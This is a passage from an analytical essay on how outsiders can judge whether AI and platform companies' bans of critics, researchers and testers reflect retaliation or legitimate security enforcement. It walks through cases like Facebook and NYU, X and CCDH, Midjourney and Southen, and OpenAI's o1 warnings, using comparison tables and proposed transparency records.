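A rule about conduct is usually fairer than one about identity, but it can forbid what testers need to do. Midjourney's new conduct term, for example, seems to rule out testing whether the product infringes copyright. But a ban based on identity may have nothing to do with criticism. Midjourney banned Stability AI's staff in response to scraping, although the ban was hard on employees who had done nothing wrong.

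The strongest evidence of copying is a model trained on the outputs, followed by a large volume of stored outputs. X accused the scraping company Bright Data of taking millions of records, compared with CCDH's 9,615 tweets. Breaking a rule isn't the same as copying for a rival, since CCDH did scrape Twitter, but to write a report rather than to build a social network. A developer that has published no evidence may still have some and be withholding it for security reasons, as OpenAI said it did with the July 2026 campaign.

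To find out whether a developer treats critics like everyone else, an outsider has to compare people who behaved similarly. Suppose a developer bans 10% of users who send jailbreaks and 1% of those who don't, whatever they publish. Half of the critics send jailbreaks, but only a tenth of the other users do:

| Group | Sent jailbreaks | Banned | Sent none | Banned | Total banned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
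| 1,000 critics | 500 | 50 | 500 | 5 | 55 (5.5%) |
| 1,000 other users | 100 | 10 | 900 | 9 | 19 (1.9%) |

Suppose a developer closes accounts for sending jailbreaks, without looking at users' opinions, and critics are almost three times as likely to lose their accounts because they send jailbreaks more often. The overall rates would wrongly suggest hostility to critics. Comparing only people who sent jailbreaks would correctly show equal treatment, but it could hide that a neutral rule is removing many of the people who find faults. The developer could fix this by exempting good-faith tests.

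Timing often looks like the strongest evidence of retaliation. Suppose a tester posts a damaging result and loses her account the same day. An outsider should compare how likely that is under each explanation:

odds of retaliation afterwards = odds beforehand × P(same-day ban if retaliating) / P(same-day ban if enforcing normally)

Suppose a company bans a critic the same day she posts her criticism. If a company that wanted to retaliate would do this half the time, and its normal checks would catch her on any given day 1% of the time, the ban multiplies the odds of retaliation by 50. But the company can also learn from her post which rule she broke. If normal enforcement would act on such a post the same day 25% of the time, the ban only doubles the odds. CCDH's report criticising Twitter, for example, also named the scraping tool. Southen's later bans are weaker evidence of retaliation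 than the first, because many services close the new accounts of people they have already banned. A developer can also exclude someone before they publish anything, so a lack of earlier criticism doesn't rule out a hostile motive.

A company that could have used a narrower measure and didn't may have wanted the wider effect, or it may have been careless or short of staff. Levine said Facebook could have made an exception for research. Facebook could reply that it had offered other data, but an alternative only helps if it can answer the same question. The Ad Observatory had shown that Facebook sometimes failed to label political ads, and data that relied on Facebook's own labels would probably have missed those ads.

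People can challenge a restriction only if they can see it and know what they did wrong. The o1 users received an email but had to guess which word had triggered it. A developer may have to keep its detection thresholds secret from copiers, but it can still tell a user which rule it applied and to which request. Public disclosure is also different from notice at the time of use. According to Hetzscholdt, Anthropic disclosed that it had limited how much Claude Fable 5.2 improved during training at some kinds of frontier AI research. An evaluator who has read this can allow for it, but she can't tell from an individual answer whether the limit affected it.

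An outside check can expose a false reason, as Levine's letter did. But Levine wrote that it was not the FTC's role to resolve individual disputes between Facebook and third parties, so correcting Facebook's legal claim did not get the researchers their accounts back. X had to defend its reasons to a judge only because it sued. A company that simply closes an account, as Midjourney did, may never have to explain itself.

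The answers shouldn't be added into a score, because they bear on two different questions. Timing, equal treatment and evidence of copying mostly help establish the motive. Visibility, outside review and the availability of a narrower measure mostly help establish whether the exclusion was fair, whatever the motive. A company can sincerely fear copying, benefit commercially from the exclusion and still shut out a researcher needlessly.

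When a company has both security and commercial motives, it helps to ask what it would have done if security had been its only concern. Facebook could have commissioned its own audit of the extension and told the team what to change. OpenAI could have sent stern warnings to accounts that extracted reasoning in bulk and milder notices to users who used the word "reasoning" once.

### The test applied

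| Question | Facebook and NYU | X and CCDH | Midjourney and Southen | OpenAI and o1 users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct or identity? | Conduct: scraping | Conduct: scraping | Unclear; Midjourney gave no public reason | Conduct: seeking hidden reasoning |
| Evidence of copying? | Scraping, but not for a rival | Scraping on a small scale, not for a rival | None public | None public about the people warned |
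| Critics treated like others? | Unknown | Partly: X also sued a commercial scraper | Unknown | Apparently |
| Followed criticism? | Yes, but also earlier warnings | Yes | Yes, the same day | No sign of it |
| Narrower measure? | Yes: a research exception | Yes: a public reply to the report | Yes: a warning, or permission to test | Yes: warnings only for repeated extraction |
| Visible? | Yes | Yes | The ban was, but not the reason | Partly: users had to guess the trigger |
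| Outside check? | The FTC, on one claim | The courts | None | None |
| Verdict | Unnecessary exclusion of scrutiny; motive uncertain | Aimed at criticism, pending the appeal | Probably aimed at criticism, on one-sided evidence | A screen against copying that also caught researchers |

I am most confident about X, because a judge examined its reasons and found that they made little sense. My judgment of Facebook could change depending on how it treated similar extensions from companies that never criticised it. If it tolerated them, privacy would look like a pretext, but if it shut them down too, the case would look more like a strict rule badly applied. For Midjourney, it would help to know whether anyone had flagged Southen's account before he posted his results.

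The same test gives shorter answers for the rivals and customers that developers restricted in 2025 and 2026:

| Case | Most useful answers | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Windsurf | Identity: a rival might buy it; no public evidence of copying | Exclusion of a possible rival, not of a critic |
| OpenAI | Disputed conduct; Anthropic promised a narrower measure by keeping evaluation open | Uncertain, because nobody outside knows whether evaluation continued |
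| Cursor | Ownership and expected conduct; long notice; a contract replaced the cut-off | Mainly a screen against copying, perhaps mixed with OpenAI's dispute with Musk |
| Claude Fable | Conduct, with the same rule for everyone; hidden for two days | Aimed at rival developers, but the secrecy could have spoiled evaluators' results |

### Records that would let an outsider decide

Most of the uncertain answers depend on information that only the company has. A developer could publish totals and let an outside reviewer inspect the individual cases in confidence. Four records would be especially useful:

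| Record | Detail needed | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals, suspensions and closures, by reason | Separate counts for copying, jailbreaks, ownership and conflicts of interest | The developer could put critics under a vague heading such as "safeguards" |
| Error rate for researchers | An outsider's review of a random sample, separate from other customers | A count of successful appeals leaves out people who never appealed |
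| Time to restore access | The median and the slowest tenth of cases | The median hides a few researchers who waited for months |
| Exemptions requested and granted | Type of applicant, reason for refusal and time taken | People who expect a refusal may never apply |

The EU's Digital Services Act already requires something similar from online platforms when they moderate content. They must report how many complaints they received, the median time they took to decide, how often they reversed a decision, and how accurate their automated tools are. AI developers could use the same measures, although these rules were not written for companies that sell access to a model.

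A developer that publishes an error rate for account closures should also publish the counts behind it, because it could truthfully report the same mistakes as very different percentages. Suppose a developer has 10,000 registered researchers and closes 400 of their accounts in a year. An outsider reviews 200 of the closures, chosen at random, and finds that 14 were mistakes. That is 7%, with a margin of error of roughly 3.5 percentage points. If 7% of all 400 closures were wrong, about 28 researchers lost their accounts by mistake, or 0.28% of the 10,000.

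The reviewer should also decide who counts as a critic by matching published findings to account records. If the developer kept its own list of critics, the comparison would be easier, but the developer could also use the list to exclude them.

Totals can reveal a pattern but can't settle an individual case, particularly when only a handful of critics have lost access. To judge a single case, the reviewer needs to see when the developer first flagged the account, which requests it relied on, who made the decision and whether that person knew about the criticism. For example, the claim that Midjourney retaliated against Southen would be much weaker if its log had a flag for bulk downloading from the week before he posted his images, and much stronger if the first entry was a link to his post with no mention of any rule.
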